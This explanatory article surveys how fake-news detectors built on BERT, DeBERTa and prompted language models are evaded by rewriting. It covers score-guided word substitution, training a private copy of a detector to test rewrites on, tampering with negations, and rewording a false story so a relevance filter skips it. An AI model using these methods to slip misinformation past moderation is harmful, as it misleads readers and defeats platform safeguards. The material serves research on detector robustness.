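# How fake-news detectors are evaded by rewriting, and what they assume about ignored content

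## What does a fake-news detector read, and how does it decide?

A fake-news detector is a program that labels a news article or a claim as reliable or false. Interest in these programs grew with the term "fake news", which surged in web searches around the 2016 US presidential election. Social-media companies have since used related software to pick out posts for human fact-checkers. The author of a false story may be able to change the detector's label by editing the text while keeping the story intact. Computer scientists call this an evasion attack, meaning a change made to the input after training that causes the detector to mislabel it.

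Although detectors use two labels, researchers disagree about what counts as false. Many definitions require an intention to deceive. The survey *Combating Fake News* (Sharma, Qian and colleagues, 2018) drops that condition and includes any published article or message that carries false information. This suits a program, which can read the text but seldom has information about the motive. Satire is hard to classify under either definition, and only some collections of examples include it.

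### From web page to label

Suppose a website reports that a regional hospital has run out of insulin and is hiding the fact. The page arrives through a crawler or a platform's own stream of posts. A relevance filter then determines whether the article will be judged at all. Depending on what the operator wants, the filter may pass on only news, only health and politics, or only widely shared posts.

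Even people find that judgement hard. Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, had annotators sort 312 web texts linked from the fact-checking site Snopes to find those that spread the claim under discussion. They kept 145 and set the rest aside, 38 of them as irrelevant. The first two annotators disagreed on about half of the 312. The first had called 52 of the disputed texts irrelevant, and the second thought 16 of these spread the claim. A platform's filter has to make similar judgements automatically, and an author may target the filter instead of the detector behind it.

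An article that passes the filter is then prepared for the detector. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) turned 7.2 million articles from 2017 to 2022 into a test collection called misinfo-general. They removed about 1.5 million duplicates, along with pages that contained little besides markup, and ended with 4.2 million articles. They replaced web addresses and publishers' mentions of themselves with neutral placeholders so that a model could not simply use them to identify the source. The models then received at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article. This cut off much of the text of long articles, so the story a detector classifies can differ from the one people read.

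The detector then scores the prepared text. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026), the detector turns an article into 300 numbers that summarise its vocabulary and 35 more for its genre, topic and persuasion techniques. A small neural network reduces these to one score between 0 and 1, and the article counts as propaganda if the score is at least 0.5. In general, if article x has score s(x) and the threshold is t, the label is "false" when s(x) ≥ t. *MANTIS* (2026), a study of how detectors cope with rewritten news, instead compares the probabilities of "real" and "fake" and takes the larger. With only two labels, this is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. An author trying to evade the detector only needs to get the hospital story's score below t, not make the story look trustworthy.

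The operator then acts on the label by removing the article, ranking it lower or sending it to a human reviewer. The operator can use one score for all three actions, with a different threshold for each, because sending a true report to a reviewer does less harm than removing it.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 articles of which 100 are false.

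| | Label: false | Label: reliable |
|---|---|---|
| **False article** | 80 | 20 |
| **Reliable article** | 40 | 860 |

Precision is the share of flagged articles that are false, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of false articles that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 73%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall.

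Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 94% in this example, but a program that called every article reliable would reach 90% and catch nothing. Accuracy also changes little when articles evade the detector. If rewriting gets 20 of the 80 flagged articles past it, recall falls from 80% to 60%, while accuracy falls only to 92%.

### Words, evidence and readers' reactions

A content-based detector judges only the words of the article. An evidence-based detector also retrieves other documents and compares the article with them. For the insulin story, these might be a statement from the hospital or reports in other newspapers. The detector usually then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient to settle it. This method has its own weakness, because the result depends on which documents the search finds.

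Other detectors look at who shares an article, how quickly, and what people write underneath. According to Faye and colleagues, some of these methods have passed 99% accuracy with four days of sharing data, but that delay makes them of little use against a fresh story. They may also be better at judging websites than articles. *Identifying Fake News from Twitter Sharing Data* (2019) started with one list of unreliable sites and tried to find the sites on another list using only users' sharing habits. The system caught few of the individual links but many of the sites, counting a site as suspicious once it had flagged more than 5% of the site's links. *Reasoning through Evolution* (2026) reports that detectors built on sharing patterns lost accuracy when they were trained on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, and tested on articles from other collections.

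Detectors often combine the three kinds of input. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats the article, its social context and the evidence as separate layers, each open to manipulation, and adds the checking procedure as a fourth. An author who can only edit the text can most directly influence a content-based detector. There are three common ways to build one.

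The oldest kind of detector counts words. It multiplies each word's frequency in the article by a factor that is large for words rare across the collection and small for words like "the", a weighting known as TF-IDF. A classifier such as a support vector machine learns from labelled examples how strongly each word indicates each label, and the article's score is a weighted sum. A program that counts single words, like the one in Torabi Asr and Taboada, ignores word order. If "cover-up" has a high weight towards "false", replacing it with "delay" lowers the score regardless of what the sentence now means.

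A fine-tuned transformer starts as a neural network, such as BERT or its relative DeBERTa, that has already learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts it based on the surrounding tokens, so "denied" can be represented differently in "the hospital denied the report" and "the hospital denied patients insulin". A final layer turns the result into a probability for each label. Fine-tuning trains the network further on labelled news, changing its weights to raise the probability of the correct label whenever that probability is low. Training tries to reduce the loss −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label of article x.

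A prompted large language model can classify news without having been trained on labelled news. The operator gives the model an article, asks whether the article is real or fake, and allows a one-word answer. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and its choice between "real" and "fake" serves as the label. What it learned in training about hospitals, insulin or the website in question can affect that choice.

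In *MANTIS*, fine-tuned models were still more accurate than prompted ones on articles that nobody had rewritten. On a set of political news from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, BERT labelled 87.0% of articles correctly and its variant RoBERTa 89.9%, while seven prompted models ranged from 66.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 81.1% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). That test set has only 90 articles, so the gap between BERT and the best prompted model amounts to about five articles. The comparison on GossipCop is more reliable because it uses 1,584 test articles. BERT labelled 74.8% of those correctly and the best prompted model, Qwen2.5-72B, 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

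Fine-tuned models do not always score higher, though. Verhoeven and colleagues measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels. Their fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 scored 0.46 and a prompted Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.25. On a smaller, more evenly spread sample of 28,000 articles, a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before answering scored 0.52 and the fine-tuned model 0.41. The written reasoning often mentioned publishers and people whose reliability the model had already learned. Some of its advantage may therefore come from recognising names, which would not help with an unknown website.

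### Whose labels does the detector learn?

Detectors are trained on labelled articles, and good labels take a lot of work to produce. Fact-checkers can rate a claim, an article or a publisher. Claim labels are the most exact, but someone has to investigate every claim. Rating a publisher takes one decision and labels thousands of articles. Misinfo-general uses ratings of 488 publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, a database run by volunteers, and treats everything from a "questionable", "conspiracy-pseudoscience" or satirical publisher as unreliable.

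Many well-known collections mix labeling methods. In the PolitiFact set, the verdict on one claim becomes the label of the entire article. In some collections, including GossipCop, fact-checkers verified one class of articles individually, while the other class came in bulk from publishers whose reputations matched the label.

Publisher labels are easy to collect but often wrong about individual articles, because unreliable sites also carry accurate reports. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from across the publisher classes and judged 30 of them likely or almost certainly not credible. Of those 30, 26 came from publishers in the questionable or conspiracy groups, so the labels are related to credibility. But a model trained on them can also do well by learning the writing styles of certain websites, without learning anything about falsity.

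In 2018, Torabi Asr and Taboada trained a word-count classifier on roughly 20,000 articles from eight sources, labelled trusted, satire, hoax or propaganda according to where they appeared. It did well on test articles from other websites that were labelled the same way, with an F1 score of 0.75. They then tested it on articles that people had assessed individually. On 360 satirical and legitimate articles with matching topics, it gave both kinds a similar mix of labels. On 1,380 articles about the 2016 election, "hoax" was its most frequent label in every category, including the articles that human raters had found mostly true. It did better on 145 Snopes texts, which covered varied topics and where it labelled false articles "hoax" or "propaganda" more often.

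The classifier's labels correlated with the human ones in all the test sets. But much of what it had learned seems to have been topic and house style, which stop being useful when true and false articles discuss the same election.

Later work by Verhoeven and colleagues gives a better idea of how large the problem is. Their DeBERTa model's correlation score fell from 0.48 to 0.37 when they tested it on publishers missing from its training data. The fall was larger, from 0.56 to 0.19, when they trained it without any right-leaning publishers and then tested it on them. By contrast, the score did not fall when the model was trained on other news and tested on articles about COVID-19. Limiting the training data to the most prolific publisher of each class widened the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers to about 0.5. However, the same kind of model scored only 0.18 at naming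 an article's publisher once the placeholders were in, so recognising individual websites cannot account for all of its success.

Very high scores are suspect for the same reason. Faye and colleagues recall that a fine-tuned RoBERTa separated articles by five propaganda sites from mainstream news with 99.7% accuracy, and that simple word counts reached 98.5%. They took these results as a warning about the data. In their own experiment, a model that used only the article's vocabulary had an F1 score of 88.5 on a random split and 0 on unseen sources. This model may never have learned to tell propaganda from mainstream news. The first score is what a program would get by calling every article propaganda, since about 79% of the test articles were, and the second is consistent with calling none of them propaganda.

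Detectors that are given the publisher's name rely on it. In *Fake News Theories* (2026), source credibility made up 97.2% of the feature importance in a classifier trained on GossipCop, and 45.8% on another collection, ReCOVery. The GossipCop figure is probably partly due to how that collection was labeled.

### What platforms do with the score

Facebook's *Seeing the Truth* (2018) describes software that predicts which articles are likely to contain misinformation and moves them up the queue for outside fact-checkers. Its parent company, Meta, still describes a similar system for countries outside the United States. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the software uses signals from how people respond to a post, including comments that express disbelief and reports of false information. A post that the software predicts is misinformation may appear lower in the feed for a time,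 before any fact-checker has seen it. Meta's *approach to misinformation*, an undated page, also lists machine-learning models among the signals. Meta removes misinformation only in limited cases, according to *Our approach to misinformation* (2025). Automated tools and human reviewers check advertisements separately before publication, according to Meta's report under the European Union's disinformation code.

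Most of the signals that Meta names are readers' reactions, which a reworded article changes only indirectly. Outsiders cannot tell from Meta's description what kind of classifier reads the text, whose labels it learned from, or what score pushes a post down the feed, so they cannot work out how much rewriting would get an article under that score. The European code has been part of the Digital Services Act since July 2025 and brings yearly audits, but these check whether a company keeps its commitments and do not make its threshold public.

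In the United States, the software appears to do less than it did. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace fact-checking there with Community Notes, short corrections that users write and that appear only when contributors who usually disagree both find them helpful. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed a note does not affect how widely a post spreads. Futurism's *Audible groaning* relays a report by the newsletter Platformer that Meta had also switched off the machine-learning systems that limited viral hoaxes, and that internal documents had put their effectiveness above 90%.

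Elsewhere, Meta's fact-checking programme is still running, though perhaps not for long. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, aiming to replace fact-checkers there as well, according to Boursorama's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine* (2026). Interia's *Nowy plan Mety wywołał oburzenie ekspertów. Użytkownicy ocenią, co jest prawdą* adds that users cannot see the notes during the test and that the fact-checking programme continues unchanged until Meta decides whether the new system works.

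## What must a threat model say about the attacker?

Platforms keep their classifiers and thresholds private, so evasion researchers have to pick a detector they can test and make assumptions about the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change, and what resources those changes require. Two studies can reach very different results on similar detectors because they assumed different attackers.

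### The attacker's search

Let x be a false article, such as the story about a hospital hiding an insulin shortage, and let f(x) be the detector's label for it. S(x) stands for the set of admissible rewrites, the edited versions that the threat model counts as still telling the same story. The attacker looks for a version x′ such that

x′ ∈ S(x) and f(x′) = reliable.

A rewrite x′ evades the detector if its score s(x′) is below the threshold t. Such a rewrite exists exactly when the lowest score among all the rewrites is below t, so their average score doesn't matter. A detector that catches 999 of 1,000 versions still fails if the attacker publishes the one it misses.

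Ordinary accuracy misses this because it tests each article in a single version. Robust accuracy is the share of articles that the detector labels correctly in every admissible version:

robust accuracy = (number of articles with f(x′) = y for all x′ in S(x)) / (number of articles)

Here y is the article's correct label. The article's admissible versions include the original, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

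Most studies of attacks report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked articles whose label changes. Suppose a detector labels 80 of 100 articles correctly and an attacker reverses 20 of those 80 labels. Accuracy under attack is then 60%, but the success rate depends on which articles are counted. It is 25% if the study attacks only the articles that the detector labeled correctly, and 20% if it divides by all 100.

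There are too many versions of a text to compute robust accuracy by trying them all. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allows each word up to eight replacements and lets S(x) contain every combination. Twenty words with eight replacements each give 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹. For the film reviews used in the paper, the median number of versions was 10³¹ and the largest was 10²⁷¹.

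Researchers therefore estimate an upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy. An attack searches only part of S(x), so an article that survives it may still have a version that changes the label. This makes accuracy under attack an upper bound. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no member of S(x) changes the label. It gives a lower bound, because the proof can fail for an article that is safe. If 50 of 100 articles survive an attack and a certificate covers 35, robust accuracy is between 35% and 50%. A study that reports only an attack gives only the upper bound, which may overstate the detector's robustness.

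The answer also depends on how the researchers define S(x), because adding versions to the set can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. If the set contains only the original, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. If it contains every possible text, robust accuracy is zero for any detector that ever uses both labels, since some text will always get the wrong label.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows how much an attack's success rate can depend on which rewrites are allowed. The paper tests TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. When replacements had to be closer in meaning and pass a grammar checker, the same search procedure's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The tests used reviews, so these percentages do not carry over to news. TextFooler's reported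 success rate had been higher than an older program's, but the older program's search succeeded more often when both followed the same stricter rules.

For news, there is no obvious limit on how much an attacker may change the text. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) ask how many words one can swap in a real news piece before it loses credibility, and they decline to set a number. Their benchmark, BODEGA, scores an attack zero if the detector's label stays the same, and otherwise between 0 and 1, with higher scores for rewrites closer to the original in meaning and spelling. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off but makes the average score harder to interpret. An average of 0.4 could come from near-perfect rewrites of 40% of the texts or from rougher rewrites of most of them.

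### Goals, knowledge and limits

The attacker's goal determines which changed labels count as successes. In an untargeted attack, any change counts, even one that hurts the attacker because the detector now flags a false article it had wrongly passed. BODEGA's targeted attack counts only non-credible texts that the detector had caught and now lets through. Switching from untargeted to targeted can raise or lower the score. Against a fine-tuned BERT, the best attack on rumour threads rose from 0.20 to 0.39, while the best attack on fact-checking claims dropped from 0.53 to 0.41.

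An attacker may also want the detector to reject true stories. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) covers both attackers who want false stories accepted and propagandists who want true ones suppressed. The second goal is harder to reach by rewriting alone, because whoever wrote the insulin story can edit it but cannot edit the newspaper report that refutes it. He would have to circulate a reworded copy of that report, or use comments or planted evidence, which are separate kinds of attack.

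A threat model must say how much the attacker knows about the detector. With white-box access, the attacker has the model and can calculate how strongly each word pushes the score up or down. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be scores or just labels. Suppose the insulin story scores 0.83, and replacing "hiding" lowers the score to 0.74 while replacing "regional" changes nothing. An attacker who sees the scores keeps the first change and drops the second. One who sees only labels gets "false" for all three versions and can't tell that the first change helped.

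In BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues find it unrealistic to assume that someone attacking a social network's detector knows either everything about it or nothing. Platforms' secrecy rules out white-box access, but so many developers build on the same few language models that an attacker can guess the general design. BODEGA therefore assumes grey-box access, in which the attacker has the detector's scores, its training data and a description of its architecture. The paper concedes that this is generous, since real attackers do not currently see scores. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which studies language models used as classifiers in general, assumes an attacker who sees only labels and may not even know which model produced them.

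There is also a good argument for assuming that the attacker knows how the detector works. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) gives the attacker the detector's details, citing Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it is public. It also assumes that the defender does not know which attack is coming. A label-only test estimates what an outsider could do today, so a platform that runs only that test is relying on the detector's details staying secret. A test with full knowledge estimates how well the defence would still work if those details leaked.

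A threat model must also specify what the attacker can edit. An author controls the headline and body of his own article. BODEGA lets the attacker change all the text that the detector receives, including other users' replies in a rumour thread and the Wikipedia passages that accompany a claim. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by pointing out that anyone can reply from an anonymous account and that vandals alter Wikipedia. But this attacker must do more than rewrite his own text, so a success rate from this setting may overstate what rewriting achieves.

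The query budget is the number of versions an attacker may submit before giving up or being noticed. If each rewrite had an independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of q rewrites passes would be 1 − (1 − p)^q. With p at 5%, at least one of ten rewrites would pass about 40% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 99% of the time. Real rewrites of one story are not independent, since a detector that catches one will often catch similar ones. But an attacker who learns from each answer can do better than one who tries rewrites at random.

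The BODEGA benchmark counts an attacker's queries to the detector but doesn't limit them. BERT-ATTACK, one of the word-swapping programs in the benchmark, needed an average of 910 queries per text on full news articles and 76 on single sentences. Bethany and colleagues allow ten, because commercial services limit the number of requests and charge for each one. A limit of ten would probably stop most of BERT-ATTACK's searches on news articles before they finished. It offers less protection against an attacker who knows the training data, because he can train a private copy of the detector, query the copy without limit and submit only the most promising version of the text. On a platform that moves a post down the feed without notifying its author, the author may not be able to tell whether the detector flagged it.

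Finally, the attacker has to keep his readers. A version of the insulin story in flat administrative prose might pass the detector but interest nobody. Published threat models address this indirectly by requiring rewrites to be fluent and close in meaning to the original. Morris and colleagues list four kinds of requirement a study can impose: the same meaning, correct grammar, limited change in spelling, and nothing that would make a reader suspect tampering. How strict the last one should be depends on the audience. Their example is a pirated PDF, whose readers know someone has altered it and don't mind. Similarly, readers who already distrust the hospital may forgive odd spelling, but a site posing as a local newspaper has to avoid it.

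### The adversary and the verifier

A threat model should also state what the defender knows and who moves last. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes fake news as a game between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary produces false stories to order, usually ones likely to be viral or persuasive, which must seem realistic to both readers and the verifier. The verifier classifies stories as real or fake, with access to unlimited real news but few fakes from any particular adversary. A platform collects such fakes when it blocks an account, so it has none from new accounts.

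Zellers and colleagues built Grover to act as the adversary. It is a language model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date, author and website. They then trained several models as verifiers on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human-written ones from April 2019, and tested them on 8,000 more, where guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Against the largest version of Grover, with 1.5 billion parameters, a verifier based on that version labelled 91.6% of articles correctly. A Grover verifier of about BERT-Large's size scored 79.5%, and BERT-Large itself 68.0%, so both the verifier's size and its similarity to the generator helped.

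The verifier's accuracy also depended on the examples available to it. With only 16 to 256 articles from the adversary's own generator, accuracy stayed around 50%. Adding articles from a smaller Grover model raised it to about 78%.

For each pairing, the researchers tried six generator settings and reported results for the one that gave the verifier the lowest accuracy in a preliminary test. The adversary could choose a setting but, unlike an attacker with a query budget, could not revise a particular article after seeing its label.

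In Zellers and colleagues' experiments with Grover, "fake" meant machine-written. A verifier trained this way would flag an accurate report that an honest newspaper had drafted with Grover, but its training would not lead it to flag a lie written by a person. Zellers and colleagues also named, but did not study, the threat of an adversary who modifies a few sentences of a human-written article.

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who uses a language model to plant false statements in otherwise trustworthy articles. Stylometry is the statistical analysis of writing style. The paper calls its verifier, a Grover detector, "adaptive" because it trains on a limited set of the attacker's texts. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, knows of the defence and changes the attack to meet it. The paper also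 tests a "zero-shot" version, in which the verifier gets no examples from the attacker.

In one experiment, Grover answered questions about CNN articles, and each answer became an addition to the article. Annotators discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and marked the others true or false. The adaptive verifier then separated articles with true additions from those with false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. The false additions tended to be longer, which helped the verifier, and its accuracy dropped to 62% on false answers of up to ten words. One volunteer who did the same task reached an F1 score of 0.68, close to the verifier's 0.71. Another, who could look things up, reached 0.84.

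The same kind of verifier did far better at its original task. When used to distinguish wholly human articles from articles in which about 1% of the text was machine-written, it was right 95% of the time with the attacker's examples and 37% without them. It could detect the machine's style but had difficulty distinguishing true from false sentences written by the same machine.

The table compares five threat models.

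| | Goal | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zellers and colleagues | Machine-written story passes as human-written | Verifier's accuracy at each generator setting | Writes the whole article | Six settings |
| Schuster and colleagues | False statement in a true article passes as true | Nothing | Adds an answer, or adds and removes negations | No trial submissions |
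| Przybyła and colleagues | Any label changes, or a non-credible text passes | Scores, labels, general design, training data | All text the detector receives | Unlimited, but counted |
| *From Insight to Exploit* | Text evades detection and keeps its meaning | Labels | The input text | No limit given |
| Bethany and colleagues | False claim passes as true, or true claim as false | Labels | Wording of a claim of one or two sentences | Ten |

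The success rates from these studies are not comparable, even where the detectors are similar. Only the last study sets a budget that resembles a commercial limit, at ten attempts, but it uses short claims, so it does not show how well ten attempts would work on a full article. None of the five measures how many people would read or share the result. Zellers and colleagues came closest by asking people to rate trustworthiness on a scale up to 3. Human-written propaganda articles averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewrites of them averaged 2.42.

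### Which edits leave the story the same?

An attacker can get a false article past a detector in two ways. One is to reword a false story, in which case the correct label stays "false" and the detector's output should too. The other is to change the facts of a true story while leaving its style alone, in which case the correct label changes from "reliable" to "false" and the detector's output should change with it. Both give the reader a false article, but only the first is an evasion attack under the formula above, because the second produces a text outside S(x).

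Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, tried the second method on Fakebox, a detector that checks whether an article's title and text are written like real news. They took real articles that Fakebox had rated impartial and tampered with them by hand in three ways:

- **Distorting facts.** They replaced "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout an article about Walmart. The score fell by 0.0073 on a scale from 0 to 1.
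- **Exchanging subject and object.** A sentence about police shooting a gangster becomes one about a gangster shooting a policeman. The score did not change at all, because the article still contained the same words equally often.
- **Confusing causes.** They merged an article about Walmart, which scored 0.7151, with an unrelated one about Cleveland politics, which scored 0.7652. The combined article scored 0.8585, higher than either.

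These are individual cases, and Zhou and colleagues give no overall success rate. They do show clearly what Fakebox was measuring.

Schuster and colleagues tested a similar idea on a larger scale. They took *New York Times* articles, deleted some occurrences of "not" or "no", and inserted the same number elsewhere, so that counting negations would not reveal the changes. They used the language model GPT-2 to find the places where a negation would sound most natural. After training on such articles, the verifier distinguished altered from unaltered ones with 53% accuracy when there were two changes, which is barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 65% with six or ten changes, but at ten the verifier still missed more than half of the altered articles.

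People did better at two changes, with an F1 score of 0.74, though the researchers had highlighted the negations for them. They recognised 91% of the genuine articles and 59% of the altered ones. Schuster and colleagues checked the altered articles that people had missed and found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them, so readers may have been right to see nothing wrong in the rest. Automatic tampering is about as unreliable at changing a story's meaning as automatic paraphrasing is at preserving it.

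Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, tested both kinds of edit. They fine-tuned BERT on LIAR, a collection of short statements by politicians, and on a Kaggle set of news articles from the time of the 2016 US election. They then used a script to negate sentences, which should reverse the label. In true statements, they replaced a Democrat's name with a Republican's or the other way round, and kept only the cases where this made the statement untrue, so the label should become "fake". They also removed adverbs such as "totally" from fake statements, which should not change the label.

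| Edit | Should the label change? | Labels changed, LIAR model | Labels changed, Kaggle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate sentences | Yes | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Swap politicians' parties | Yes | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Remove intensifying adverbs | No | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The Kaggle model labelled 98.8% of its test articles correctly, but it gave nearly all of them the same label after they were negated, so it must have been relying on something other than what the articles asserted. The LIAR model changed its labels more often, but it was right on only 57.5% of the original statements, so a changed label is weak evidence that it recognized the change in meaning. Flores and Hao point out that the models passed only the test that required them to keep their labels, and that they may not respond to edits of this kind.

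The negation test is open to objection because a false article may deserve the same label after every sentence is negated. A single claim such as "the hospital has run out of insulin" does need the opposite label when negated, but a false article usually contains many true sentences, which negation makes false. The script was also crude and did not always produce a full negation. The party swap is better evidence because the researchers checked by hand that each change made the statement untrue. In that test, the Kaggle model kept its label 96% of the time.

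If a detector's label depends only on an article's style, so that f(x) = g(style(x)) for some function g, an author can change the facts and keep the same label by preserving the style. The label may also change when the author rewrites the style but leaves the facts alone, though it should not. Such a detector will also reject true reports whose authors do not write like journalists. Of 3,171 real articles, Fakebox rated 1,159 impartial and 1,477 biased, and was unsure about 535. Its false-positive rate was 56% excluding the unsure cases, or 47% if they are counted in the total. Many of the rejected articles read like amateur writing, and words such as "prison", "terror" and "Trump" seemed to count against an article. Fakebox's error rate on fake articles was lower, at 20% excluding the unsure cases.

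Defences meant to stop a classifier from reacting to changes that do not matter can make it more likely to ignore changes that do. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found this effect in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their result concerns classifiers in general, so it does not show how large the effect is for news detectors. The definition of robust accuracy allows the same problem. A detector that labels every article false scores perfectly on false articles, however wide S(x) is, because no rewrite can change its output. A fair test therefore needs some edits that should reverse the label as well as edits that should not.

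The tampering experiments were published between 2019 and 2022. The error rates they found for Fakebox, Grover and BERT are weak evidence of how a current language model would perform, since it may be able to identify a senator's party or detect that a story contradicts itself. The argument about style still applies to any detector to the extent that its label depends on how an article is written.

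A threat model must also define which rewrites are admissible. Requiring only that the correct label stay the same is too weak a rule for the many collections that label articles by publisher. BODEGA's news articles, for example, are labelled by the political bias of their source. Editing an article doesn't change who published it, so this rule would admit even a rewrite that completely reversed the story.

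Similar wording does not guarantee that a rewrite keeps the original meaning either. Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the highest-scoring rewrites by BERT-ATTACK against an older type of neural network and judged that 66 (82.5%) kept the original meaning. One of the failures changed a single character, turning a claim about a 1986 film into a claim about a 1987 film. They accepted a news article in which "east Aleppo" had become "south Aleppo", because the rest of the text carried the original message. Zhou and colleagues would have called that edit a distortion of fact.

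Under a more useful definition, a rewrite is admissible if a fact-checker would call it false because of the same claims as the original, and if its intended readers would accept it as an ordinary article. The Aleppo edit is then admissible only if the misplaced district does not affect the verdict. The insulin story could be rewritten to say "the hospital has no insulin left and is concealing it", but not "the hospital denies running out of insulin".

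A rewrite that attributes a false claim to someone else can be hard to label. "Staff say the hospital has run out of insulin" could be literally true if a single nurse said so, but most readers would still believe there was a shortage. A strict fact-checker might call this a new claim about the staff. An author trying to evade a detector has good reason to prefer such wording, so a threat model that excludes it will underestimate the attacker. Including it requires a reason for still labelling the rewrite "false".

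## Can a detector assume that irrelevant articles are ignored?

The insulin story's author can evade the detector without lowering the story's score, by rewording it so that the relevance filter rejects it and the detector never judges it. A filter seems safe if people ignore what it rejects. The full assumption is that an article unrelated to the topic or claim at issue influences nobody, so the detector need not judge it and researchers need not count it when they evaluate the detector. The part about influence is a claim about readers that evidence could refute. The rest is a choice about how to design and test software, which makes sense only if the claim about readers is roughly right and the filter can tell which articles are irrelevant.

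### Who makes the assumption?

Researchers tend to say openly that they discard irrelevant articles, but leave implicit the assumption that readers ignore them. *Towards Automatic Fake News Detection* (Conforti, Pilehvar and Collier, 2018) divides the work into four steps: spotting a claim that may be false, tracking the articles that discuss it, working out whether each article agrees with it, and combining those judgements into a verdict. The tracking step filters out unrelated articles, and the paper leaves them out of its experiments because judging agreement takes far more understanding than spotting an unrelated article. That reason concerns how hard the tasks are and doesn't address whether unrelated articles influence readers.

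Other systems build this assumption into their structure. In *CODE at CheckThat! 2022*, Blanc, Pritzkau and colleagues (2022) combined two BERT-based classifiers, one to label texts as relevant or irrelevant to the task and one to assign them truth values. A false article that the relevance classifier rejects gets no truth value, even if the other classifier would have easily labelled it false.

Researchers who study attacks make the assumption too. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) describes a program that writes comments under news articles to mislead detectors that use comments. The researchers expected a platform's defences to filter out irrelevant comments before they reached the detector, so they trained the program to stay on topic. Zellers and colleagues only imply something similar. They argue that anyone who makes fake news for advertising money or propaganda has to produce only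 stories that will spread or serve an agenda. If so, a false story that does neither is not worth writing, and little is lost if a detector misses it.

### What the assumption buys

The main benefit of filtering is that the detector has less to check. People make far more claims online each day than fact-checkers or their software can examine, and *Leveraging Social Discourse to Measure Check-worthiness of Claims for Fact-checking* (2023) gives this as the reason for selecting claims before checking them. A filter also removes recipes and match reports, which the detector may not have been trained on.

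The assumption also appears to limit the attacker only slightly. If off-topic articles have no effect, an author who wants people to believe in the insulin shortage must keep writing about the hospital and its insulin, so a detector can rely on those subjects appearing in the text. The tampered articles that Zhou and colleagues got past Fakebox met this requirement, since they kept their original subject matter and stayed close to their headlines.

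The limit also works only if the filter's criteria for relevance match the readers'. Suppose a platform's filter passes articles on health and politics, and the author turns the insulin story into one about a footballer who nearly died at the regional hospital because it had no insulin. The filter may classify this as sport. Local readers will still learn that the hospital has run out, and some may pay more attention because of the footballer. The author needs a version that readers find relevant but the filter classifies as irrelevant, and readers' interests don't rule one out.

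### Do readers ignore off-topic articles?

Research on engagement (clicks, shares and comments) suggests that articles unrelated to a false claim can help it find an audience. Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, modelled a repeated game between a news outlet and its readers. The outlet chooses whether each story is true or false, and readers choose whether to engage with it. In the model, an outlet that wants to spread false stories does best by mixing them with true ones. It publishes more false stories when engagement is high and returns to true stories when engagement drops, to draw readers back. Somewhat inattentive readers can engage more with its false stories than its true ones, even though they prefer the truth.

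The researchers then compared the model with real behaviour. They asked 511 people from the general population, and 119 Twitter users who had shared links to fake-news sites, which headlines they would click or share. Both groups strongly preferred headlines they thought were accurate. The researchers also collected 20,000 accuracy ratings for 1,000 headlines, from 20 misinformation sites and 20 mainstream ones, and compared the ratings with the headlines' engagement on Facebook. Headlines that people rated as more accurate got more engagement if they came from mainstream sites, but less if they came from misinformation sites.

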